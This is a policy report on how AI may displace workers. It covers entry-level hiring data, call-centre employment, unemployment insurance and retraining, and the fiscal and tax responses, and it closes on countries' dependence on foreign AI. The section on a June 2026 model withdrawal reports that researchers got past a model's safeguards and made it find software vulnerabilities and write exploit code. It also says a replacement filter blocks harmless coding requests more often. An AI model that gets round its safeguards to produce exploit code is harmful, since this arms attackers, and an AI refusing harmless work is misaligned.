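This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline in entry-level jobs, but it has two limits. The data stop in December 2024, when most workers were using chatbots to draft and look things up. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would also miss damage that falls on both. If an accounting firm that used AI took clients from one that didn't, jobs could disappear at the second firm. Both firms could also stop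 recruiting trainees because they expected AI to do the work soon.

Yale's Budget Lab tracked how the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have been shrinking as a share of employment, but the lab found broad stability. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

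| Study | Who is in it | Most recent data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Millions of US employees, by age and occupation | June 2026 | 19% shortfall for ages 22–25 in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations | December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab | The whole US labour market | Update of October 2026 | No clear link between AI use and employment |

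These results can be reconciled. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11 per cent fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore removes at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in a national total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide displacement. Surveys can also miss the fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the US government's household survey is much smaller than the ADP data, which limits what economists can learn from it about narrow age groups.

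Unemployment is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They also found no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. This fits the Census Bureau's result, because a computer science graduate working in a shop counts as employed.

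The remaining dispute is about the cause of the gap, which the Danish finding leaves unresolved. A government planning for a shock can still take the payroll evidence seriously, because the gap has kept widening while the models have improved.

### Call centres and the Philippines

AI's effect on jobs should appear early in call centres, and their employment has begun to shrink worldwide. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since 2009. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move with other white-collar employment, but since ChatGPT's launch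 it has stalled or fallen while the rest has kept growing.

Most people who leave don't move up. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million, and expected to employ 1.73 million in 2026, according to industry association figures reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The association has an interest in good news, and its count includes back-office work as well as calls. But the Philippines could be gaining jobs even while the world total falls. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries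 can trade labour more easily when AI removes language barriers.

The sector forecast that its revenue would grow by 5.3 per cent in 2026, down from 6.9 per cent in 2025, and its workforce by 2.8 per cent, down from about 4 per cent. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its jobs target for 2028 from 2.5 million to a best case of 2.14 million. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan attributes the cut partly to an unrealistic original target, which would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Punongbayan adds that firms might have hired more without AI, and that American proposals to discourage offshoring could hold back investment regardless of AI. Nobody has published the industry's employment by age, according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, so any squeeze on new entrants would be hard to detect.

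Even a small fall in employment worldwide could be a national crisis for the Philippines. Outsourcing earned the country $40 billion in 2025, about 8 per cent of GDP, and employed 1.9 million people, about 4 per cent of workers. If foreign clients cut their spending by a quarter, the country would lose $10 billion of export income and perhaps 475,000 jobs. The clients would keep the savings, so little of the money would create other work in Manila or Cebu. Thousands of people with the same skills would be looking for jobs in the same cities at once, and the restaurants and landlords that depend on their wages would then lose income.

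The decision to cut jobs would also be made abroad, where Philippine ministers have little influence. The World Bank already considers the country's risk of AI displacement higher than its income level would suggest, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines global success* (2025). The same reasoning applies to a region that depends on one insurer's claims centre, or to a city with many junior programmers.

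### Three scenarios for the next five years

The most alarming prominent forecast is Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. American unemployment peaked at 10 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis and at 14.8 per cent in April 2020. The forecast requires very rapid progress in AI capabilities, and Amodei thinks another year or two of the present trend would probably be enough. It also requires employers to adopt AI about as fast as it improves, for which there is much weaker evidence. Tessari L'Allié also expects white-collar layoffs in Canada but gives no unemployment rate.

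Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025, as a middle case, that widespread adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers but add only about half a percentage point to unemployment during the transition, because most of those workers would find other jobs.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects much less. He predicts that AI will add under 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, assuming companies will find it profitable to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in that time. He does not turn this into an unemployment rate, but change that slow would be hard to distinguish from ordinary job turnover. His estimate predates today's AI agents, so the share of tasks worth automating may already be higher.

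The speed of displacement matters as much as the total. Suppose AI displaces 7 per cent of workers and each takes nine months to find another job. If the losses were spread evenly over ten years, 0.7 per cent of workers would lose their jobs each year, adding about 0.5 percentage points to unemployment at any one time (0.7 × 0.75). If the same losses happened over two years, they would add 2.6 points, or more than 5 if jobs became so scarce that the search took 18 months. A government might cope easily with the first case and badly with the last, although the same number of people would have lost their jobs.

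### What a plan could watch

The unemployment rate rises only after most of the displacement process is over. Governments could track earlier steps, but each available measure is delayed and misses some cases. The delays below are approximate.

| Indicator | What it detects | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms' AI use | Adoption | Weeks for short surveys, a year or more for detailed studies | Firms can adopt AI without cutting jobs |
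| Online job adverts | Plans to hire | Days | Employers advertise jobs they may not fill |
| Official vacancy surveys | Unfilled jobs | 5 weeks in the US, 8 in Canada | Little detail on entry-level jobs |
| Payroll records by age and occupation | Fewer new entrants | 1 to 2 months | Few countries publish them |
| Unemployment benefit claims | Dismissals | 5 days in the US, 7 weeks in Canada | Most first-time jobseekers can't claim |
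| Unemployment rate | People looking for work | 1 to 2 weeks after the month ends | Counts a graduate in a shop job as employed |

Data on benefit claims arrive quickly but would not have shown the change that has happened, because it came through hiring. On 24 September 2026 the economist Guy Berger reviewed claims, job adverts and weekly payrolls, and concluded that the American recovery was regaining momentum (Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). A government that watched only the totals would have seen nothing wrong, even though the Census Bureau had published its findings on graduates earlier that month.

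Payroll records by age and occupation are the most useful data to add. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the American figures every month in its *Canaries Dashboard*. Denmark's tax authority already collects earnings, hours and occupation for every job each month, so a government with similar records could produce the same figures without a new survey. A country that has only a household survey would need to survey more young people.

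Sensitive indicators produce false alarms. Job adverts in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so an alarm based on adverts alone would have wrongly signalled that AI was displacing workers. Even well-tested rules fail, as the Sahm rule did in the summer of 2024. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, but no recession followed that signal.

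Waiting for certainty also lets job losses mount. In the two-year version of the example above, 3.5 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year. In a country with Canada's 21 million workers, about 370,000 more people would be displaced during six months spent confirming the trend. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework ties three tiers of response to unemployment levels. Unemployment is a good trigger for expensive measures because it is hard to dispute, but measures that depend on it would start late.

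As with safety incidents, governments can start inexpensive preparations on weaker evidence than expensive ones require. If hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs fell for two or three quarters while AI adoption rose, a government could check that its benefit system was ready for more claimants and ask large employers about their hiring plans. It could also draft legislation for emergency spending, but hold the money until benefit claims or unemployment figures confirmed the job losses.

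## Supporting workers and public finances after sudden job losses

Rich countries support people who lose their jobs mostly through programmes designed for recessions, when employers cut staff and later hire again. AI could remove some jobs for good. Benefits meant to last until employers recover may then run out before workers have learned another trade, and subsidies that keep people in their old jobs would only postpone the loss. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its *Economic Policy Framework* that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a temporary shock or a lasting fall in demand for human labour. Governments may therefore have to start paying for support before they know how long the job losses will last.

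The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a country with a working benefits system.

| Instrument | What it pays | How soon it can start | Cost | If the job won't return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance that expands automatically | Part of former pay, for longer when unemployment is high | Weeks | Rises with the number of claimants | Buys time, then runs out |
| Short-time work subsidy | Part of the pay for hours an employer cuts | Weeks if a scheme exists | Partly wasted on jobs that were safe anyway | Poor fit |
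| Wage insurance | Part of the gap between old and new pay | A year or more for a new scheme | Limited by caps and time limits | Good fit if other jobs exist |
| Retraining | Courses, and often living costs | Months to enrol, up to years to finish | Often thousands of dollars a person | Good fit if the new skill stays in demand |
| Broad cash payments | A flat amount to everyone who qualifies | About two weeks at best | Very high | Replaces income but doesn't lead to a job |

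### Unemployment insurance that expands automatically

Unemployment insurance generally pays laid-off Americans about half their former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see two advantages in using it to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. It already exists, and claimants don't have to show why their job disappeared. Proving the cause would be hard, because a company that lays off 200 accountants may have lost customers and bought new software in the same quarter.

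Automatic expansion makes benefits last longer once unemployment passes a level set in law, without a new vote. Canada already does this region by region. Its employment insurance pays 55 per cent of insured earnings, up to a cap, for 14 to 45 weeks, depending on how much the person has worked and how high regional unemployment is.

The American version, Extended Benefits, dates from 1970 and works less well. Under the standard rule, a state's claimants get up to 13 more weeks of benefits when the rate of claims among insured workers is at least 5 per cent and at least 20 per cent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. If AI pushed the rate to 10 per cent and kept it there, the state would fail the 20 per cent test in the third year, because the earlier average would also be 10 per cent. Anthropic notes that the triggers can take effect late and unevenly and that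 Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions, and suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

Support needs to arrive quickly because job losses may be sudden. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. A government could therefore see years of mild change followed by a surge in unemployment claims. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* says the American system is unprepared for such a surge unless Congress acts. During the pandemic, many states' old computer systems were overwhelmed, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars wrongly.

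The benefits would also be small for higher earners. California has long paid at most $450 a week, about 16 per cent of a $150,000 software salary. In the Philippines, where call centres are a large employer, the social security system pays half of insured salary, up to a cap, for at most two months.

Unemployment benefits leave a bigger gap for young people, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim them. The clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people. Anthropic proposes a monthly payment for people who have used up their benefits and for new entrants who can show they have looked for work without success. But the payment would start when unemployment reached about 10 per cent, and hiring of young people has fallen at much lower unemployment rates.

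### Short-time work

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer with too little work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the government pays part of the lost wages. Germany's version, *Kurzarbeit*, replaces 60 per cent of lost net pay, or 67 per cent for parents.

About 1.5 million people were on *Kurzarbeit*, Germany's short-time work scheme, at its peak in May 2009. German output fell by roughly 5 per cent that year, yet unemployment barely rose. An OECD study by Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn compared how employment responded to falling output in countries with and without such schemes. It estimated that *Kurzarbeit* saved a little over 200,000 permanent jobs, which implies that many of the 1.5 million would have kept their jobs without it. Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt attributed much of the German result to firms' cautious hiring in the preceding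 boom, which left them with fewer people to dismiss, and to agreements at many firms that let staff work off banked overtime.

German exporters were waiting for foreign customers to return, and most did within two years. A bank that has automated its loan processing has no such recovery to wait for, so paying it to keep the old staff on short hours would delay their search for other work and spend money that could have supported that search. The scheme could still help nearby businesses. If a town's call centre closed, a subsidy might keep its restaurants open through a bad year while the former call centre staff found new jobs.

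Anthropic suggests a tax credit lasting several years for companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles. This suits permanent change better than *Kurzarbeit* does, because workers leave obsolete tasks. But companies could claim the credit for people they would have kept anyway, or for old jobs with new titles. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

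### Wage insurance

Displaced workers often have to accept lower pay in a new job. Wage insurance covers part of the difference for a limited time. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme founded in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 and over could receive half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose annual pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

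Wage insurance payments begin only when the person starts work, so they reward taking a job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the effect of eligibility by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with those just too young. According to Dynan and colleagues, the three researchers estimated that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. The American evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, because the government saves on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax.

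Results elsewhere are less encouraging. In a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, researchers randomly offered some displaced workers 75 per cent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a full-time job. The offer had little effect on how soon they found one, and this evidence deserves particular weight because the experiment was randomised. A German scheme also produced weaker results than the American one. Governments therefore shouldn't budget on the assumption that wage insurance will pay for itself.

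The American rules would also exclude many people displaced by AI. In its later years, TAA paid wage insurance only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. An accountant whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would not have qualified. A programme for office workers would need a higher limit and cost more.

Governments also have to decide who qualifies for a new scheme. TAA required officials to establish that trade had caused the layoff. Dynan and colleagues think that identifying AI as the cause could be even harder, and that workers displaced by other technologies could reasonably object to being left out. As a compromise, they suggest covering structural losses, such as mass layoffs or jobs lost in a shrinking occupation, but not ordinary turnover.

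### Retraining and the China shock

TAA failed to reach most of the people hurt by Chinese competition. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's industrial growth from that of changes in American demand. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by 0.6 percentage points, and annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government payments rose by only $58 per person, of which TAA contributed 23 cents, far less than medical and disability benefits.

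Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that the hardest-hit places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, about a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off. Too few people had moved away or changed industry to offset the losses.

Workers might recover more easily from job losses caused by AI than from those caused by Chinese imports, at least in some ways. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre find that workers in occupations exposed to AI tend to be better able than others to change jobs, although millions of them, many in clerical and administrative roles, would struggle. Office jobs are also less concentrated in single-industry towns than furniture or textile factories were. But retraining could help less. A laid-off machinist could train for an office job that Chinese imports didn't threaten, while a laid-off bookkeeper may train for another job that AI becomes able to do.

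The workers who did get TAA training benefited for a while. Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. Those who received the training and other support earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman thinks the effect faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI makes those skills change faster, a three-year course could be out of date soon after the student finishes it.

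Other government retraining has a mixed record. The best results come from short programmes that screen applicants, teach skills for a particular local industry and help with problems outside the classroom. They tend to produce large and lasting gains, but they depend on employers who are hiring, so they are hard to expand during a wave of layoffs. The United States would also be starting from a low base, since its public spending on training and employment services, as a share of GDP, is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies.

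### Broad cash payments

Canada showed in 2020 how quickly a government can support people who lose their income. Its employment insurance system could not process the surge of claims, so parliament created the Canada Emergency Response Benefit (CERB) on 25 March, and applications opened 12 days later. The benefit paid $2,000 every four weeks to people who had lost their income because of Covid-19 and had earned at least $5,000 in the previous year. Applicants only had to declare that they qualified.

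About 8.9 million people received the benefit, which cost about $82 billion, or roughly $9,200 per person. Checking eligibility afterwards was difficult. In 2022 the auditor general identified $4.6 billion of payments to ineligible people across Canada's pandemic benefits for individuals. The government had accepted some of that loss in order to pay people quickly.

Canada designed CERB for temporary pandemic closures. Most recipients expected to return to the same kind of work, and the government did not need to plan for years of payments. CERB is a good model for the first three months of an AI shock, when officials are still working out who has lost jobs or income, but a poor one for the years afterwards. Its requirement that applicants had previously earned at least $5,000 would also exclude graduates who had never found a job.

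A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would avoid that problem but cost far more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, equal to nearly all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Much of the money would also go to people who still had jobs.

Cash does not replace the other things people get from work. Dynan and colleagues cite an American survey of 12,000 people in which 39 per cent wanted a guaranteed public job if machines did almost all paid work, and 31 per cent preferred a universal payment. They think that if jobs disappeared permanently, governments could pay people to care for children and the elderly, which takes little equipment and, for some tasks, little training. They doubt that construction projects like those of the 1930s would work again, because construction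 now needs more skilled labour and machinery.

### The double pressure on budgets

When a worker is displaced, the government pays benefits and loses the income tax and payroll contributions that came from the worker's wages. Canada's federal government gets nearly half its revenue from personal income tax, so it is heavily exposed to this loss of revenue.

Suppose AI displaces 5 per cent of workers in a country with 20 million, or 1 million people. Suppose also that each receives $25,000 in support over a year, roughly eight months of Canada's maximum unemployment benefit, and would otherwise have paid $15,000 in tax and contributions. The annual cost to the government is $40,000 a person, or $40 billion in total.

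That figure assumes nobody finds work for a year. The next table varies the share of people who find work after six months. It assumes that everyone else stays unemployed for two years with full support, and that those who return to work pay as much tax as before.

| Share re-employed after six months | First year | Second year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
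| 50% | $30 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 80% | $24 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |

The worst case costs two and a half times as much as the best, so helping people into work a few months sooner can save a lot of money. Moving 100,000 people from the long-term group into jobs at the six-month point would save $6 billion over the two years, so the help would break even at $60,000 per person.

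The table understates the cost when people take lower-paid jobs. If the half who found work each paid $5,000 less in tax, the second year would cost another $2.5 billion. Ending support after one year would cut the government's second-year cost in the top row from $40 billion to $15 billion, but families would lose $25 billion in support. Research on American households finds that spending falls sharply when unemployment benefits run out, so shops and landlords would lose income too. If AI displaced another million people in the second year before any of the first million had found work, that year would cost $80 billion.

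A government can borrow $40 billion for a year or two. Canada spent about twice that on the Canada Emergency Response Benefit alone. Borrowing is harder to justify if the jobs never return, because the cost would recur every year.

AI might still improve public finances over several decades. Dynan and colleagues modelled the American budget in four scenarios. In the most disruptive one, employment falls by about 6 per cent over 30 years, while faster productivity growth makes the economy 35 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Federal debt ends up lower by 49 per cent of GDP. The reduction would be 94 per cent of GDP if some of the extra income went to workers, because the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

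Those results depend on slow change and on public spending growing more slowly than GDP. In the mildest scenario, that slower spending growth accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Dynan and colleagues warn that politicians may not let pensions and public services fall so far behind everyone else's income. The model covers the country where most of the leading AI companies pay tax. A country that buys their services could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining revenue from the companies' profits.

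### Replacing the lost revenue

If income moves from workers to business owners, governments can raise revenue from it by taxing spending, capital or AI itself, or by owning shares. How much a country could collect depends on where the profits, computers and customers are.

| Source of revenue | What a country without AI companies could collect |
|---|---|
| Corporate profits | Tax from local firms that save money by using AI, but little from the developer |
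| Capital gains and wealth | Tax on residents who own AI shares |
| Compute | Tax on data centres within its borders, whose owners could build elsewhere |
| AI use, measured in revenue or tokens (the units of text that models process) | Tax on local use, which local customers would partly pay through higher prices |
| Consumption | Tax on household spending, wherever the seller is |
| Public shareholdings | Dividends and gains on any shares it can afford to buy |

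Suppose a Canadian insurer replaces 1,000 claims staff, each paid $60,000 a year, with an American model that costs $10 million a year. At the rate in the illustration, the government loses $15 million in income tax and contributions. The insurer saves $50 million. If it keeps all of that as profit, a corporate tax of 26 per cent raises $13 million, nearly enough to replace the lost revenue, though not to support the staff. If competition forces the insurer to cut premiums instead, customers get the savings and corporate tax raises almost nothing. In both cases, most of the tax on the developer's profit goes to the United States. The Philippines would do worse, because the companies that save money by replacing its call centres are mostly foreign too.

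A tax on AI use would reach foreign developers more directly, but their home government may object. In 2024 Canada passed a 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. President Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and Canada abandoned the tax that month, just before the first payments were due. A tax on AI revenue would probably meet the same resistance. Consumption taxes are less likely to provoke objections because they treat foreign and domestic sellers alike. But the unemployed pay them too, so a government would need to exempt basic goods or return part of the revenue to poorer households.

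Any government can buy listed shares in a foreign AI company, even if it cannot tax that company, and dividends are harder for the company to avoid paying than taxes. But a government would need a $1 trillion fund, paying out 4 per cent of its value each year, to earn $40 billion a year. If it borrowed the money, it would be betting that the shares would return more than the interest on its debt. Private investors may also take much of the gain before a company lists its shares. Tessari L'Allié includes stakes in foreign laboratories among the options for governing AI, but for the influence and board seats they bring rather than for revenue.

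Anthropic names capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible tax bases for a period of extreme unemployment and says it is willing to pay its fair share. It doesn't yet endorse a specific tax or propose a rate for that scenario. A country without AI companies would be unwise to count on tax revenue from them in the first years of a shock. Its most dependable sources of revenue are its own firms' profits and its residents' spending, both of which it already taxes.

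### Recent proposals and what governments have enacted

The newest large plan is *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, published in December 2026 by a bipartisan task force. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, ran the task force with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia benefits if employers adopt AI quickly and would lose from a tax on computing. When SCSP announced the project, an Nvidia vice-president presented investment in the workforce as a way to secure America's competitive position.

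The U.S. AI task force found no mass unemployment from AI but thought it prudent to prepare. It wants government to set labour-market thresholds in advance that would trigger expanded support. It also wants its 19 recommendations designed or implemented within 12 to 24 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) lists measures for workers, including paid entry-level residencies, changes to unemployment insurance, adjustment assistance for people displaced by AI, and help with relocation. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would pay for training and transitions, possibly with revenue from the AI sector, but the task force gives no amount or mechanism.

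| Proposal | What starts or expands support | Main support for workers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP and Nvidia task force | Labour-market thresholds set in advance | Residencies, unemployment insurance changes, AI adjustment assistance | Undecided |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, then above historical peaks | Wage insurance and training first, then longer benefits, then lasting income support | Existing budgets and borrowing, later new taxes |
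| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Job loss | Training, paid work that leads to a credential, a stronger safety net | A tax on large technology companies |
| Third Way | A jump in layoffs | National unemployment insurance and federal wage insurance | Partly revised employer taxes |

The third of these is a Senate bill. Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) include teachers' and truckers' unions and a former head of the US labour statistics agency. The task force leaves open who would pay, but under the bill the industry would pay into an "AI Horizon Fund". The plan from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would replace the patchwork of state benefits with a guaranteed minimum.

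The proposals differ on whether workers who lose their jobs to AI need their own programme. The task force wants adjustment assistance specifically for AI. In the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, Mary Beech favours larger, longer and more widely available unemployment benefits for all workers. Beech warns that a separate AI programme would struggle to define who qualifies and could lapse if Congress failed to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapsed this way, so workers who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022 can't use it. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to rebuild their membership. That would be slow to set up in the United States, where union membership is at a historic low.

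No national government appears to have enacted income support that starts when AI displaces workers. The closest American measure is the investment accounts that the federal government opens for newborns, which Anthropic would like to extend to adults. Those accounts were not created to address AI and will take decades to grow. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, chaired by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican speaker, is still preparing its policy playbooks.

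Canada's 2024 budget set aside $50 million over four years to retrain workers affected by AI. That is $50 each for the million people in the illustration. The government announced a new AI strategy in June 2026. The union federation NUPGE objected in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy promised legislation without dates and did nothing to strengthen labour law.

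### Whether early support slows adjustment

Solon, a Hudson Institute fellow, and Gramm, a former US senator, argue that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else. They fear that a larger safety net could leave millions of people idle. Part of their argument is supported by Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis, who found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end. Extending benefits at the first sign of trouble might therefore keep some people out of work who could have found jobs, and make companies wait longer for the staff they need.

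How much this matters depends on how many jobs are available. When vacancies are plentiful, an extra month of benefits can prolong unemployment by a month. But when thousands of former call centre staff are applying for the same few jobs, someone who searches harder mostly gets a job that another applicant would have got. Studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic found that people searched for work almost as hard when benefits were longer or larger, and that the money helped families pay for essentials. Job losses were widespread in both periods, so the studies don't show that generous benefits would be harmless at 5 per cent unemployment.

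Governments can also design support to speed up the change. Wage insurance pays only once a person starts work, and people on extended benefits can be required to train or look for work. The objection is strongest against open-ended subsidies for obsolete jobs and weakest against preparations that pay nobody yet, such as replacing old benefits software or writing a trigger for support into law.

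## Losing access to foreign AI models, chips and computing

An employer that replaces staff with a foreign AI model can later lose access to the model as well. Tessari L'Allié raised this risk with Canadian MPs in January 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He warned that Canada buys most of its computing power from American data centres, and that workers are already forgetting how to do tasks that AI does faster. Five months later, the US government made an American company withdraw its two best models worldwide in one evening.

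### Four layers of dependence

An AI tool in a hospital or bank needs chips, a data centre, a model and the software that staff use. A different company often controls each layer, and access can end at any of them. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who controls it | How access could end | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers such as Nvidia, with factories in Taiwan | Export controls, a war over Taiwan | Months or years, because installed chips keep working |
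| Data centres | Mostly American cloud companies | A government order, a cyberattack, a power failure | Minutes to hours |
| Models | American and Chinese developers | Export controls, new company policies, a price rise | Hours for a withdrawal, weeks for new terms |
| Services | Software companies, some of them local | The loss of any layer below, or the vendor's bankruptcy | Hours, often with no explanation |

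Chips are the part of the AI supply chain with the fewest suppliers. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes in a paper on sovereign AI that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips. The largest contract chipmaker, TSMC, is in Taiwan. Data centres are also concentrated. According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

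Buying from a local supplier may not protect a country from losing access to foreign AI. A Danish hospital's scheduling software could come from a Danish company and still send every request to an American model running on American chips in an American company's data centre.

Access can also end without a ban. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A hospital whose privacy rules forbade that would have had to stop using the model. Prices can also change quickly. Many subscribers could use Fable 5 within their normal plans for only the first week of July, and then had to buy credits.

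Cyberattacks can spread far beyond their targets. In 2017, a self-copying program infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. A similar attack on a large cloud company could interrupt every AI service it hosts.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

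The government heard about the finding and wanted the models taken down. *The Anthropic episode*, by Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, pieces together the press accounts. Officials reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal covering all users, and the dispute culminated in a ninety-minute ultimatum.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

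The Commerce Department often sends private "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment for particular customers in China. The Anthropic directive was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreigner in the world.

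In its letter, the Commerce Department also treated answering a question over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would grant the power that the department assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and few courts settle a new legal question that quickly.

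American organisations got access back first.

| Period | Users in the United States | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for some vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 for selected organisations | Neither model |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected organisations | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 only after further talks |

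Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so customers got back a slightly different product.

The original danger may have been small. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading.

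### What users abroad lost

Losing access in June was a mild test for most foreign customers. The two models had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built an essential service on them. Every other Claude model kept working, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before.

Losing all of Anthropic's models would have been far worse. The company reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously and that businesses had no ready alternative.

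Cyber defenders had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry, which was starting to use such models to find and fix software flaws. A defender who lost Mythos 5 halfway through checking a bank's systems would have had to continue with a weaker tool, while criminals could keep using the tools they already had.

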